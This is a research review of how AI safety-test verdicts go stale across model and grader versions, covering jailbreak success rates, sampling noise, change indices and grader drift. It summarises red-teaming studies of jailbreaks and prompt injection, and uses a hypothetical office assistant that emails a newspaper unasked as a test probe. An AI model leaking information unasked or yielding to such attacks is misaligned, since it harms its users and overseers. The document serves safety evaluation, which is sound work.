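The change of annotators is a serious weakness. The paper's statistical analysis of refusals lists 29 participants, the sum of the two groups' sizes (17 and 12), so the groups probably had no members in common. A stricter second group would produce the same result as a less safe second generation. The analysis of harm ratings allows for differences between individual annotators, but it cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the generation if nobody rated both generations. Having the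 second group rerate some of the first generation's responses could have shown whether it was stricter. Exact agreement between annotators also fell, from 79% on GPT-4o to 62% on GPT-5, probably because it is easier to agree about a refusal than about an answer.

Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm ratings to frequent refusals, but their own counts contradict this, since GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often than either Claude model. Their evidence that safety can move in different directions within one model family is more useful. Between generations, GPT's attack success rate rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images and fell from 30% to 26% on text-only prompts. They report only averages, but because every prompt has human ratings for both generations, their data could also show how many prompts changed verdict. That count would be closer to a stale rate than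 anything now in print.

### Newer versions that gave more harmful answers

A new release can also be less safe than the one before it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, with two automated attempts at each. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five grader models classified it as harmful. The share of attempts that produced a harmful answer fell from 5.76% with Opus 4.8 to 2.72% with Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% with Fable 5.1.

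The categories did not move together. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Confirmed harmful answers | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

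Fable 5 was much safer than Opus 4.8 overall but slightly worse on information and politics. Fable 5.1 was much worse than Fable 5 overall but slightly better on child safety.

Franco reports rates, not flips on individual requests, but the rates limit how many flips there could have been. Of 15,652 attempts per model, 426 succeeded against Fable 5 and 1,282 against Fable 5.1. If the attempts are matched one to one, between 5.6% and 8.4% of those that were harmless with Fable 5 became harmful with Fable 5.1. For the previous update, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, that share was at most 2.9%, and at least 53% of the harmful answers disappeared. These shares roughly correspond to the two switching rates in the decay model, and they suggest that the rate at which safe results turn unsafe can at least roughly double from one release to the next.

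The last step has a confound. Another language model worded the prompts, and Franco used a newer one for the round with Fable 5.1. The harmful requests were the same, but the prompts that reached the models differed, and a more capable attacking model would raise the rate even if the target were no weaker. Franco points out that a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer, yet child-safety failures fell from 10.2% to 5.5% on one of the two methods. He still considers only the direction of the overall change defensible, not its size. The doubling in the switching rate is just as uncertain.

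Differences in how often the models responded also explain part of the pattern. Opus 4.8 gave some response to 91% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56% and Fable 5.1 to 76%, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among attempts that did get a response, one method succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%), while the other method's rates still differed clearly (3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%). A reviewer who recorded "safe" for Fable 5 would often have been judging a refusal to engage, and that verdict might not hold for a later release that did respond. Franco recommends testing each version category by category instead of relying on an assessment of an earlier release.

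Google's open Gemma models went through a similar reversal. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, gave 400 plainly worded harmful requests to four generations. The share of harmful answers was 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%, respectively. The evidence is thin because each model was run only once and a small language model graded the answers. When a larger model checked 46 responses the small one had graded as harmful, it agreed on 34. The generations also range in size from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so they are not simple updates of one another.

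Mitra also developed adversarial prompts against each generation and replayed them on the others. Between 12% and 34% of these prompts drew a harmful answer from the model they were made for, but only 1.4% to 7.9% drew one from another generation. Some of this drop is expected, because the procedure selected prompts that worked against one particular model. A regression suite built from past failures is selected in the same way, so its "real failure" verdicts will probably become outdated faster than the behaviour of an average prompt would suggest.

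The success rate of replayed prompts also depends heavily on how a study defines success. Of the prompts replayed on Gemma 3, 44% to 46% were not refused, but only 4.5% to 6.7% produced harm. The first version of the paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. By Mitra's own estimate, this overstated success on replayed prompts by a factor of 6 to 16. A team that used refusals to estimate how many of its verdicts were out of date could be wrong by a similar margin.

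### Evidence of stability

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, points to more regular behaviour. Models resembled others in their own family more than they resembled models from other families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless prompts refused rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, and the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe answer stayed below 0.12%. Across generations of Qwen, refusals of harmless prompts stayed low and unsafe answers became slightly rarer.

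The audit used a very large sample of prompts and collected more than seven million responses, but it covered few generations per family. Differences between families were not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for unsafe answers). The two graders were again language models, and they agreed much better about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas regard one model as reasonably representative of its family for the generations they tested, but say their data cannot show whether this will hold for future generations, which would depend on developers keeping their training objectives stable.

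In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) found that newer models were generally less vulnerable to jailbreaks, most clearly within a model family. They re-evaluated 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, starting from 60 harmful questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the question and answered it completely. The grader, a small model trained for the purpose, matched human labels in 95% of 330 difficult cases.

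This result is a limited guide to stored verdicts. Developers may have trained the later models against methods that were already public, in which case the improvement might not extend to other prompts. Huang and colleagues also noticed that smaller models sometimes looked safer because they could not follow the complicated instructions and produced something useless, as in the earlier "harmless because useless" cases. Like the family audit, the study reports averages, so it does not show how many individual prompts became unsafe while the total improved.

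### How stable averages and unstable prompts can both hold

The apparent conflict is partly a matter of scale. On the biology prompts, refusal rates across the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Opus's rate rose from 75% to 91%, still among the highest. Someone comparing model families would call that consistent behaviour, even though it would change 23 outcomes in a file of 141 verdicts.

Changes in individual verdicts can also cancel out in an average, as in the invented test. The first two Gemma generations each gave harmful answers to about 21 of the 400 plain requests, so between 0 and about 42 of the verdicts on the first generation could be wrong for the second.

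When failures are very rare, however, the average failure rates are enough to show that few verdicts changed. In the Llama comparison, unsafe answers stayed below 0.12% in both generations. The churn rate cannot exceed the sum of the two failure rates, so at most 0.24% of the toxic prompts can have changed between safe and unsafe. Stored "safe" verdicts for such a test would be very reliable if the graders were right. The range is much wider for the harmless prompts. Llama refused 6.6% of them in one generation and 8.6% in the other, so anywhere from 2% to 15% could have changed. A team can do this sum for its own tests before deciding where to reuse verdicts. The result is most reassuring for tests close to saturation, which are also the least informative for a developer.

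A long-term trend can also hide a bad release. Someone who tested only the first and last Gemma generations would have seen harmful answers fall from 5.2% to 4.6% and missed the third generation, where the rate was more than twice as high. The general improvement over twelve Llama and GPT models could include similar reversals. Each reversal can make verdicts carried over from the previous release inaccurate, even if models improve over several years.

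Breaking the score down by category shows some of the changes that an average misses. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained two models on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful answers, to create drift of known strength that they could then look for. A single overall score would have missed a change concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. The Fable and Opus results also support scoring by category, since the change in failures differed by category and, on the biology prompts, by type of task.

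Stale verdicts are harder to trace to single prompts than to categories with little effort. Sheng and Lu tested whether the distance between the old and new models' outputs on an item predicts that the new model will get it wrong. None of their comparisons worked as a warning on every type of task, though the idea is plausible because an update that hardly changes an answer should seldom break it. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on safety prompts. Until someone does, a team has no proven way to pick out the stale verdicts in a category without grading or reading the new responses.

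## Repeated sampling of single test items across versions

A model's responses vary from run to run, so some of the verdicts that seem out of date after a release would have seemed so even if the model hadn't changed. To separate this variation from the effect of the update, researchers send each test item to each version several times.

### Different answers from the same model

A language model generates text by repeatedly picking the next word or part of a word from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely candidates, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely candidate.

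In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A grader labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of the prompts had responses with at least two different labels.

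The 32% figure depends on the grader and on what counts as a change. It comes from grading by a larger Llama model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the same responses, the share fell to 27.3%, and the four models ranged from 18.4% to 27.7%. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped between the three labels. That average fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

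A prompt that flips at least once in 20 runs may still behave the same way in most of them, so the chance that a second run contradicts the first is much lower than the share of prompts that flip. On Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude as the grader, an average of 5.6% of the responses to each prompt received a label other than that prompt's most common one. If a share *d* of the responses differ from the most common label, two random runs disagree with a probability between *d* and about 2*d*. A second run would contradict the first on roughly 6% to 12% of the prompts. The labels come from Claude rather than people, but they suggest how often a verdict based on one response might fail when the same model is run again.

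A test would normally keep the temperature fixed. Over five runs, 5.1% of the prompts flipped on Llama at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, Llama gave word-for-word identical responses across all five seeds for only 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors cause this variation. The grader was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses.

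Stability varied by topic. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but responses seem to vary most when it is unclear whether answering does any harm. Human reviewers probably find those cases difficult too. Rewording a prompt can also expose instability. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, coded responses by hand and found that two GPT-4 models refused over 94% of reworded attacks, yet 28% to 32% of the original attacks succeeded at least partly in one or more of 25 rewordings.

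Run-to-run noise can reverse a comparison between models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the same four model files twice on 200 safety prompts, taking one response per prompt at temperature 0. A model trained with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO gave six more unsafe responses than the baseline in the first test and 11 fewer in the second. The grader gave the same verdict every time on 98.67% of the texts it judged repeatedly, so most of the reversal probably came from changes in the responses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found smaller shifts in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They measured how much more often a model refuses harmful requests than similar harmless ones, and rerunning the same condition moved that difference by 1 to 6 percentage points.

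### Separating noise from the effect of an update

Suppose the office assistant at the candy factory writes to a newspaper in one run out of five, in both version 1 and version 2. If the team runs the probe once on each version, there is a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) that the two outcomes will differ, even though the update didn't change how often this happens. Now suppose an update raises the failure rate from 10% to 40%. With one run of each version, there is a 54% chance (0.9 × 0.6) that the team will see no failure from either.

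Across a whole test, noise can look like a substantial update. If each of 1,000 probes fails in 5% of runs, version 1 fails about 50 of them. An identical version 2 also fails about 50, but only two or three are the same ones. A team comparing the two runs would count about 95 changed outcomes and conclude that the developer had fixed almost every old failure and introduced as many new ones. The old failures seem to disappear because most of those probes failed the first time by chance, an effect known as regression to the mean. Putting these counts into the decay model would give a repair rate of 95%, even though the two versions are identical.

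Running each version twice gives a simple estimate of the noise. Let *p* be the chance that version 1 fails a probe and *q* the chance that version 2 does. One run of each version will disagree with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two runs of version 1 disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of version 2 with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of these two from the probability that a run of version 1 disagrees with a run of version 2 leaves (*q* − *p*)². In the example where the failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, the versions disagree 42% of the time and the average disagreement within a version is 33%. The difference of 9 percentage points is 0.3 squared.

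Averaged over all the probes, churn between versions minus the average churn within them therefore equals the mean squared change in each probe's failure rate. If the update did nothing, this difference should be close to zero. It can show whether a release changed the model's behaviour on the test as a whole, but not which probes changed. The team should do the second run while the old version is still available.

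### The Reliable Change Index

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the Reliable Change Index from psychotherapy research to find out which individual items changed. Clinicians use the index to judge whether a patient's score has moved by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli applied it to each test question instead of each patient, using ten answers to the question in place of the questionnaire.

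The calculation for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 runs as follows:

1. Ask each version every question ten times and record the share of correct answers.
2. Estimate how repeatable these scores are. Split the ten answers to each question into two random groups of five, correlate the two sets of scores across all the questions, and adjust for the smaller groups. The median over 1,000 random splits was 0.973 for Llama 3 and 0.966 for Llama 3.1, where 1 is perfect.
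3. Convert this reliability into a standard error by multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by √(1 − reliability). The result was 0.058 for Llama 3 and 0.062 for Llama 3.1.
4. Combine the two errors: √(0.058² + 0.062²) = 0.085.
5. Divide each question's change in score by 0.085. A result above 1.96 is a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 a reliable deterioration. If the errors follow a normal distribution, noise alone goes past these limits about 5% of the time.

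A change must therefore exceed 1.96 × 0.085, or about 0.167. Scores move in steps of 0.1, so the number of correct answers out of ten must change by at least two. A question that goes from five correct answers to six has an index of 1.2 and counts as unchanged, while one that goes from five to seven has an index of 2.4 and counts as improved.

The method's weakness is that it applies the same error to every question. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers will differ by two or more about half the time, and the index would report each of these differences as a reliable change even though nothing had changed. The combined error is too small for such questions because it also reflects the many questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which have almost no noise. Cacioli acknowledges that the error varies with difficulty,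 but says that using separate errors for different levels of difficulty produced even more reliable changes. That does not solve the problem for questions near 50%, where ten answers are too few to detect a small change.

### Changes that remain after repeated sampling

Cacioli used 2,000 questions on physics, law, psychology and economics from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

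| | Llama 3 → 3.1 (minor update) | Qwen 2.5 → 3 (new generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Questions reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Churn rate | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Excluded as always right or always wrong | 52.4% | 67.4% |

The small gains in accuracy were the net result of much larger movements in both directions. The Qwen result is hard to explain as noise, because half of the changed questions moved by at least 0.9, from almost always wrong to almost always right or the reverse. The Llama figure is less certain, because the median change was 0.5 and some of the smaller changes are probably noise. The paper also puts the number of changed Llama questions at 426 in one place and 591 in another, so the churn rate could be 21% or 30%.

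Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found that Qwen's 254 deteriorations were below the chance limit of 299. This limit appears to test the direction of the changes, not their number. If 560 changed questions were each equally likely to get better or worse, more than 299 would get worse about 5% of the time, which matches the published limit. On that reading, the result shows only that deteriorations did not outnumber improvements by an unusual margin, not that the deteriorations were noise.

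Single runs were a poor guide to the reliable changes. For the Llama update, 179 of 425 reliable changes (42%) did not appear as flips when each version answered once at temperature 0, and 83 of the 329 flips (25%) were not reliable changes. Those 83 flips were about 5% of the unchanged questions, not 25% as stated in the paper's summary.

Small open models might behave differently from the large commercial ones that most people use. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, and collected 135,000 responses. These models do not accept a temperature setting, so testers cannot use it to reduce randomness.

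Xu and Wu also set a stricter standard for a reliable change. The share of correct answers had to move by at least 20 percentage points, and the change had to pass Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split between two versions. They corrected for testing many questions at once. To check the procedure, they pooled the 100 answers to each question from both versions and randomly divided them again. In 1,000 repetitions, the procedure found no false changes.

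| Update | Test | Change in score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
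| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

At each update, the outcomes of between 12% and 24% of the questions changed, some in each direction. Since the procedure allows for noise, this is good evidence that updates to leading models can change many individual outcomes while moving the score by only a few points.

Some of the changes later reversed. In mathematics, 23 of the 100 questions changed at the first update and 24 at the second, but only 15 differed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The decay model assumes such reversals.

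With one randomly chosen run per version, 232 of the 457 reliable changes (51%) showed no flip, and another 18 showed one in the wrong direction. The 457 include changes from the direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the Llama result, this suggests a team comparing single responses will miss around half of the large changes.

Whether a verdict changes also depends on the scoring standard. Instruction-following scores fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu scored the same responses with a looser rule that allows differences in surface format. A reviewer judging substance would have kept many verdicts that a strict program would have reversed.

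An update can change individual outcomes even without new training. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared models with compressed copies, which take less memory to run, in 1,707 combinations. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median churn rate was 12%. Median churn was 4.8% for newer compression methods and 13.7% for older ones. A team whose provider switches to a compressed copy under the same name may therefore need to recheck some verdicts.

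### Predicting which verdicts will expire

Repeated runs cost money, and reading them takes time. A team could save much of both if it knew which probes were likely to give different results on the next release.

A model can respond to a test item consistently and still change its response after an update. In the 2023 toxicity study by Ma and colleagues, models that are now obsolete labeled the same text 20 times. Texts whose labels flipped at an update tended to have less consistent labels, but 63.8% of the regressions occurred where the model had given the same label all 20 times. A team that skipped probes with stable histories could therefore miss many changes.

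Ma and colleagues also found that the wording of a prompt could determine whether an update raised or lowered accuracy. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2023, accuracy on one set of comments fell by 9.6 points with a simple instruction but rose by 5.1 points when the prompt also included two examples. A verdict for one phrasing of a probe may therefore not apply to another. The researchers recommend running regression tests on meaningful groups of items, because single predictions change too often to investigate each one. In a set of discussions from the software site GitHub, for example, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the items but 90% of the regressions.

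*MUSCLE*, a 2024 study of model compatibility, tested a way to prevent flips rather than predict them. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of all answers flipped from correct to wrong. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for the new model. They trained the adapted model to match the ordinary new version where it predicted the next word correctly, and to match the old version where it didn't. This reduced the negative flips by about 40%, to 6.10%, and raised accuracy to 79.53%.

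The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, which more than doubled accuracy, the adapter reduced negative flips only from 2.47% to 2.34%. The method also requires control over training, and *MUSCLE* warns that the new model might inherit biases from the old one. If a developer used the method on safety behaviour, the old model's failures could also carry over.

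The most systematic attempt at prediction is by Sheng and Lu, who looked for negative flips in five updates between comparable models and in a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, where the new model was much stronger. They used six tests, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some of their possible warning signs came from a single model:

- how confident the model was in its answer
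- how far its first choice was ahead of its second
- how widely it spread its attention over the input

Others compared the old and new models:

- how differently they rated the possible answers or next words
- how much more likely one model was than the other to produce a given answer (likelihood drift)
- how far their internal representations of the same text had moved apart

Sheng and Lu first predicted flips from the new model's confidence alone, then added one other signal at a time. The score is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives the range over the five main updates. The last column uses likelihood drift measured on the new model's answer, which applies only to tests where the model writes its answer out.

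| Test | New model's confidence alone | Change after adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.82 to 0.85 | – |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

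Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro but was often weak on harder mathematics and programming. Comparisons between the models helped more often there, but no signal helped on every update. Combining several signals usually did no better than the best single one. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, so confidence in that decision contains most of the useful information, while a program depends on hundreds of decisions and can fail its test even when the model writes it fluently and confidently. The largest gain and largest loss in the table are both on HumanEval, where each update broke only 10 to 17 answers, so they could be partly due to chance.

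On MMLU-Pro, the difference between the two models' ratings of the answer options had a near-perfect score of at least 0.94 on every main update. Once the old answer is known to be right, any different answer must be wrong, so this signal does little more than detect that the answer has changed. It would be much less useful for safety probes, since a model can refuse a request or summarise a folder in many acceptable ways.

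The update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 shows the risk of relying on the old model's confidence. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence scored 0.30 as a predictor of which answers would break, so confident answers were more likely to break. A reviewer who started with the least certain answers would have done worse than one who picked at random.

The predictions were also weaker when the program had no record of which old answers were correct. On MMLU-Pro, the score for the new model's confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. A team with stored verdicts is in a better position because it already has a record of which old responses were safe, but errors in that record would make the predictions worse.

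Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, in three cases they chose afterwards. Choosing questions by the best signal in each case caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips, compared with about 10% for a random choice. If safety probes behaved similarly, a reviewer would find three or four times as many stale verdicts by reading the riskiest tenth of the file as by reading a random tenth, but would still miss most of them. The best signal differed from case to case. Selecting by the new model's confidence caught 40% of the flips in school mathematics after one update, but none of the 17 in programming after another.

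Flips are even harder to predict in closed models, because most of these signals require access to a model's internal calculations. The study's labels came from one response per version, so some of the flips were probably noise. Future work could first use repeated runs to identify real changes, then look for signals that predict them.

### Safety tests near the ceiling

The churn rates of 12% to 28% should not be applied directly to safety tests, because models usually pass most safety probes, whereas Xu and Wu chose tests that were difficult for the models. They rejected MMLU-Pro because, in a trial of 30 questions, only two had a success rate between 10% and 90% on any of the three models. A safety test on which nearly every response is harmless is more like MMLU-Pro than the tests they chose.

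However, a probe may only appear to be at the ceiling because the team has not run it enough times.

| True failure rate | No failure in 1 run | In 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |

A failure rate of 0.1% is hard to detect in a test, but it would produce about 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier studies of unstable responses for not converting failures into an expected number of incidents at realistic volumes of use. That expected number matters more to a safety team than whether the model usually refuses.

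The Reliable Change Index can produce many false positives in this range. Suppose that each of 1,000 probes fails in 1% of runs, both before and after an update. With ten runs per version, the scores hardly vary between probes, so the standard error is tiny and any change above 0.087 counts as reliable. A single failure in ten runs moves the score by 0.1, so about 17% of the probes would show a reliable change even though their failure rates had not changed.

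The stricter method, by contrast, would miss changes that matter for safety. If a probe's failure rate rises from 0% to 10%, 50 runs per version would produce no failures for the old model and, on average, five for the new one. Fisher's exact test gives that result a p-value of 0.056, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold even before any correction for testing many probes. The 20-point minimum would exclude the change anyway. That minimum suits a company checking whether an update will disrupt its product, but a new 10% chance of dangerous help would concern most safety reviewers.

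Larsen and Cacioli both recommend at least three runs per prompt, and Larsen recommends more at high temperatures. In Larsen's data, the most common label in three runs at temperature 1 matched the most common label in all five runs for 94.8% of the prompts. This figure is somewhat inflated because the five runs include the three. More importantly, the most common label is often the wrong thing to measure. If a model gives harmful help in 6 runs out of 20 and refuses in the other 14, its most common label is "refusal", but few reviewers would call it safe.

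A team could instead withdraw a verdict of "safe" as soon as a reviewer confirms one harmful response. That rule fits the purpose of the test better, but its results depend on the number of runs. With 1,000 probes that each fail 1% of the time, about 10 would fail in a single run and about 96 would fail at least once in ten runs. A team that ran the old version once and the new version ten times would see an apparent large decline in safety even if the two were equally safe. To compare releases, the team needs to run each one the same number of times.

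A fixed budget is sometimes better spent on new probes than on more runs of existing ones. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that researchers rarely report the resulting uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Rerunning the same 150 prompts would not show how the model responds to other requests, so a team that wants a more precise overall score should usually add new prompts. To check whether its stored verdicts still hold, however, the team needs repeated runs of the old prompts. It could run every probe a few times, then spend the rest of the budget on probes with mixed results and those where even a rare failure would be serious.

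## What happens when the automated grader changes

Comparing runs of two model versions makes sense only if the same grader scored both. Graders change versions too, and a team cannot always keep the old one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve models as essay markers and lost access to one, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through when its provider retired it.

### Old verdicts and new flags

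A stored "false alarm" means that a grader flagged a response and a reviewer disagreed, so it is a judgment about the grader as well as the model.

Suppose the old grader in the candy-factory test flagged "unrequested disclosure" whenever the assistant sent an email that nobody had asked for. Reviewers read 100 of these flags and dismissed 90 because the emails had gone to the manager who set the task. The team then stored "false alarm" as the verdict for this type of flag. A new grader raises the same flag only when the recipient seems to be an outsider. On the same 100 responses, it raises 12 flags, and 10 of them are real failures. Applying the stored verdict would dismiss all 12, including the 10 real failures. The old verdict no longer fits because the new grader is far more accurate.

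A verdict on a single probe is safer, but the new grader may flag the same response for a different reason, such as a private phone number that the old grader ignored. The new grader may also stop flagging a response that a reviewer had called a real failure. The failure count then falls, and the team may wrongly conclude that the developer fixed the problem.

These errors can occur even if the model hasn't changed. A team that has kept the previous release's responses can detect them before testing the new model by running the new grader on those responses. Because the responses are identical, any difference in the flags comes from the change of grader or from run-to-run noise in grading. An old verdict should carry over only where both graders flag the response for the same reason.

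### Shifted scale, changed order and lost resolution

The most detailed comparison of grader versions used research proposals rather than safety tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) collected 348 machine-learning proposals based on conference submissions, which human reviewers had already rated for soundness. They then had an older and a newer version of each of three open-weight models score the proposals. The proposals and the prompt stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the scores must come from the grader.

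They describe a grader's score for a proposal *x* as

score = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the grader's opinion of the proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and *w* is the weight it gives to each. The constant *b* raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and *g* converts the total into a mark on the scale. An update can change each part separately, and each change needs a different remedy:

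- If only *b* changes, the scale has shifted. All proposals move up or down together and keep their order. The team can calibrate, which means scoring a sample with both versions and working out how to convert old scores into new ones.
- If *w* changes, the order changes, because the new grader cares about different things. No conversion can repair this, since two proposals with the same old score may have different new ones. The team has to rescore everything or keep the old grader.
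- If *g* becomes flat, the grader has lost resolution and gives proposals of very different quality the same mark. There is nothing left to convert, so the team should not use the new grader.

The three updates produced the following changes on the proposals outside the calibration sample. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
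|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Kendall's tau between old and new ranking | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |

Two of these three newer graders were more lenient, although people often assume that newer graders are stricter. Sunkavalli found the same unpredictability within one family of models. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. All five version changes in that study shifted the scores by more than chance would explain. A team therefore can't use the effect of one update to adjust for the next.

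Qwen's change comes closest to a simple shift in scale. Calibration could correct most of its average change, but a straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. This is a serious limitation for stored verdicts because a calibrated grader may flag different responses than before, even if it flags about the same share and so keeps a trend line comparable.

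Gemma 4 mainly changed the order in which proposals ranked. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the older version on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest, so the average score barely changed. Every method that Zhang and Yang tried for converting old scores to new ones predicted the new scores less accurately than reusing the old scores unchanged. But Gemma 4 was also the best of the six graders. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. A team would have good reason to adopt it, but would then have to recheck the verdicts it had collected before the change.

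The new version of Mistral's scores distinguished less between proposals, with 93% receiving the same score. Its written explanations still looked normal and were specific to each proposal. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Someone who checked the grader by reading a few explanations would probably have noticed nothing wrong. In a safety test, a grader like this could score every transcript just below the threshold for a flag, and the model being tested would appear to have no failures.

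The 59% change in Mistral's top selection is less reliable than the 93%. There are so many ties that the selection depends heavily on how the program breaks them, and a second count in the same paper implies a change of about 34%. Rerunning the old Mistral grader without any update also changed 38% of its selection. Compared with reruns, the Gemma update had the largest effect, changing about 35 percentage points more of the selection, versus 14 for Mistral and 12 for Qwen.

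The Mistral failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the instructions restored part of the spread, and the same version still told good code from bad in a code review test. A published report that a grader works well is therefore weak evidence that it will work with a particular team's prompt and material.

The graders' explanations often changed along with their scores. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the explanations from the old and new versions. Among proposals whose score had moved by at least one point, the two explanations gave essentially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these comparisons against human readings, so the percentages are rough. But they suggest that when a new grader changes a score, a reviewer who dismissed the old reason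 has often not considered the new one.

Giving both versions of the grader the same list of background facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap between them.

### A check before switching

Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new grader on a small set of proposals of known quality, which takes about 200 grader calls. The team asks three questions in order:

1. Has the grader lost resolution? If more than half of the scores are identical, or the scores barely separate sound proposals from flawed ones, the team should not use it.
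2. Has the order changed by more than noise? If the two versions' rankings agree less well than either version agrees with itself on a rerun, the team should rescore everything or keep the old grader.
3. Do more than 10% of the proposals move across the pass mark? If so, the team should calibrate.

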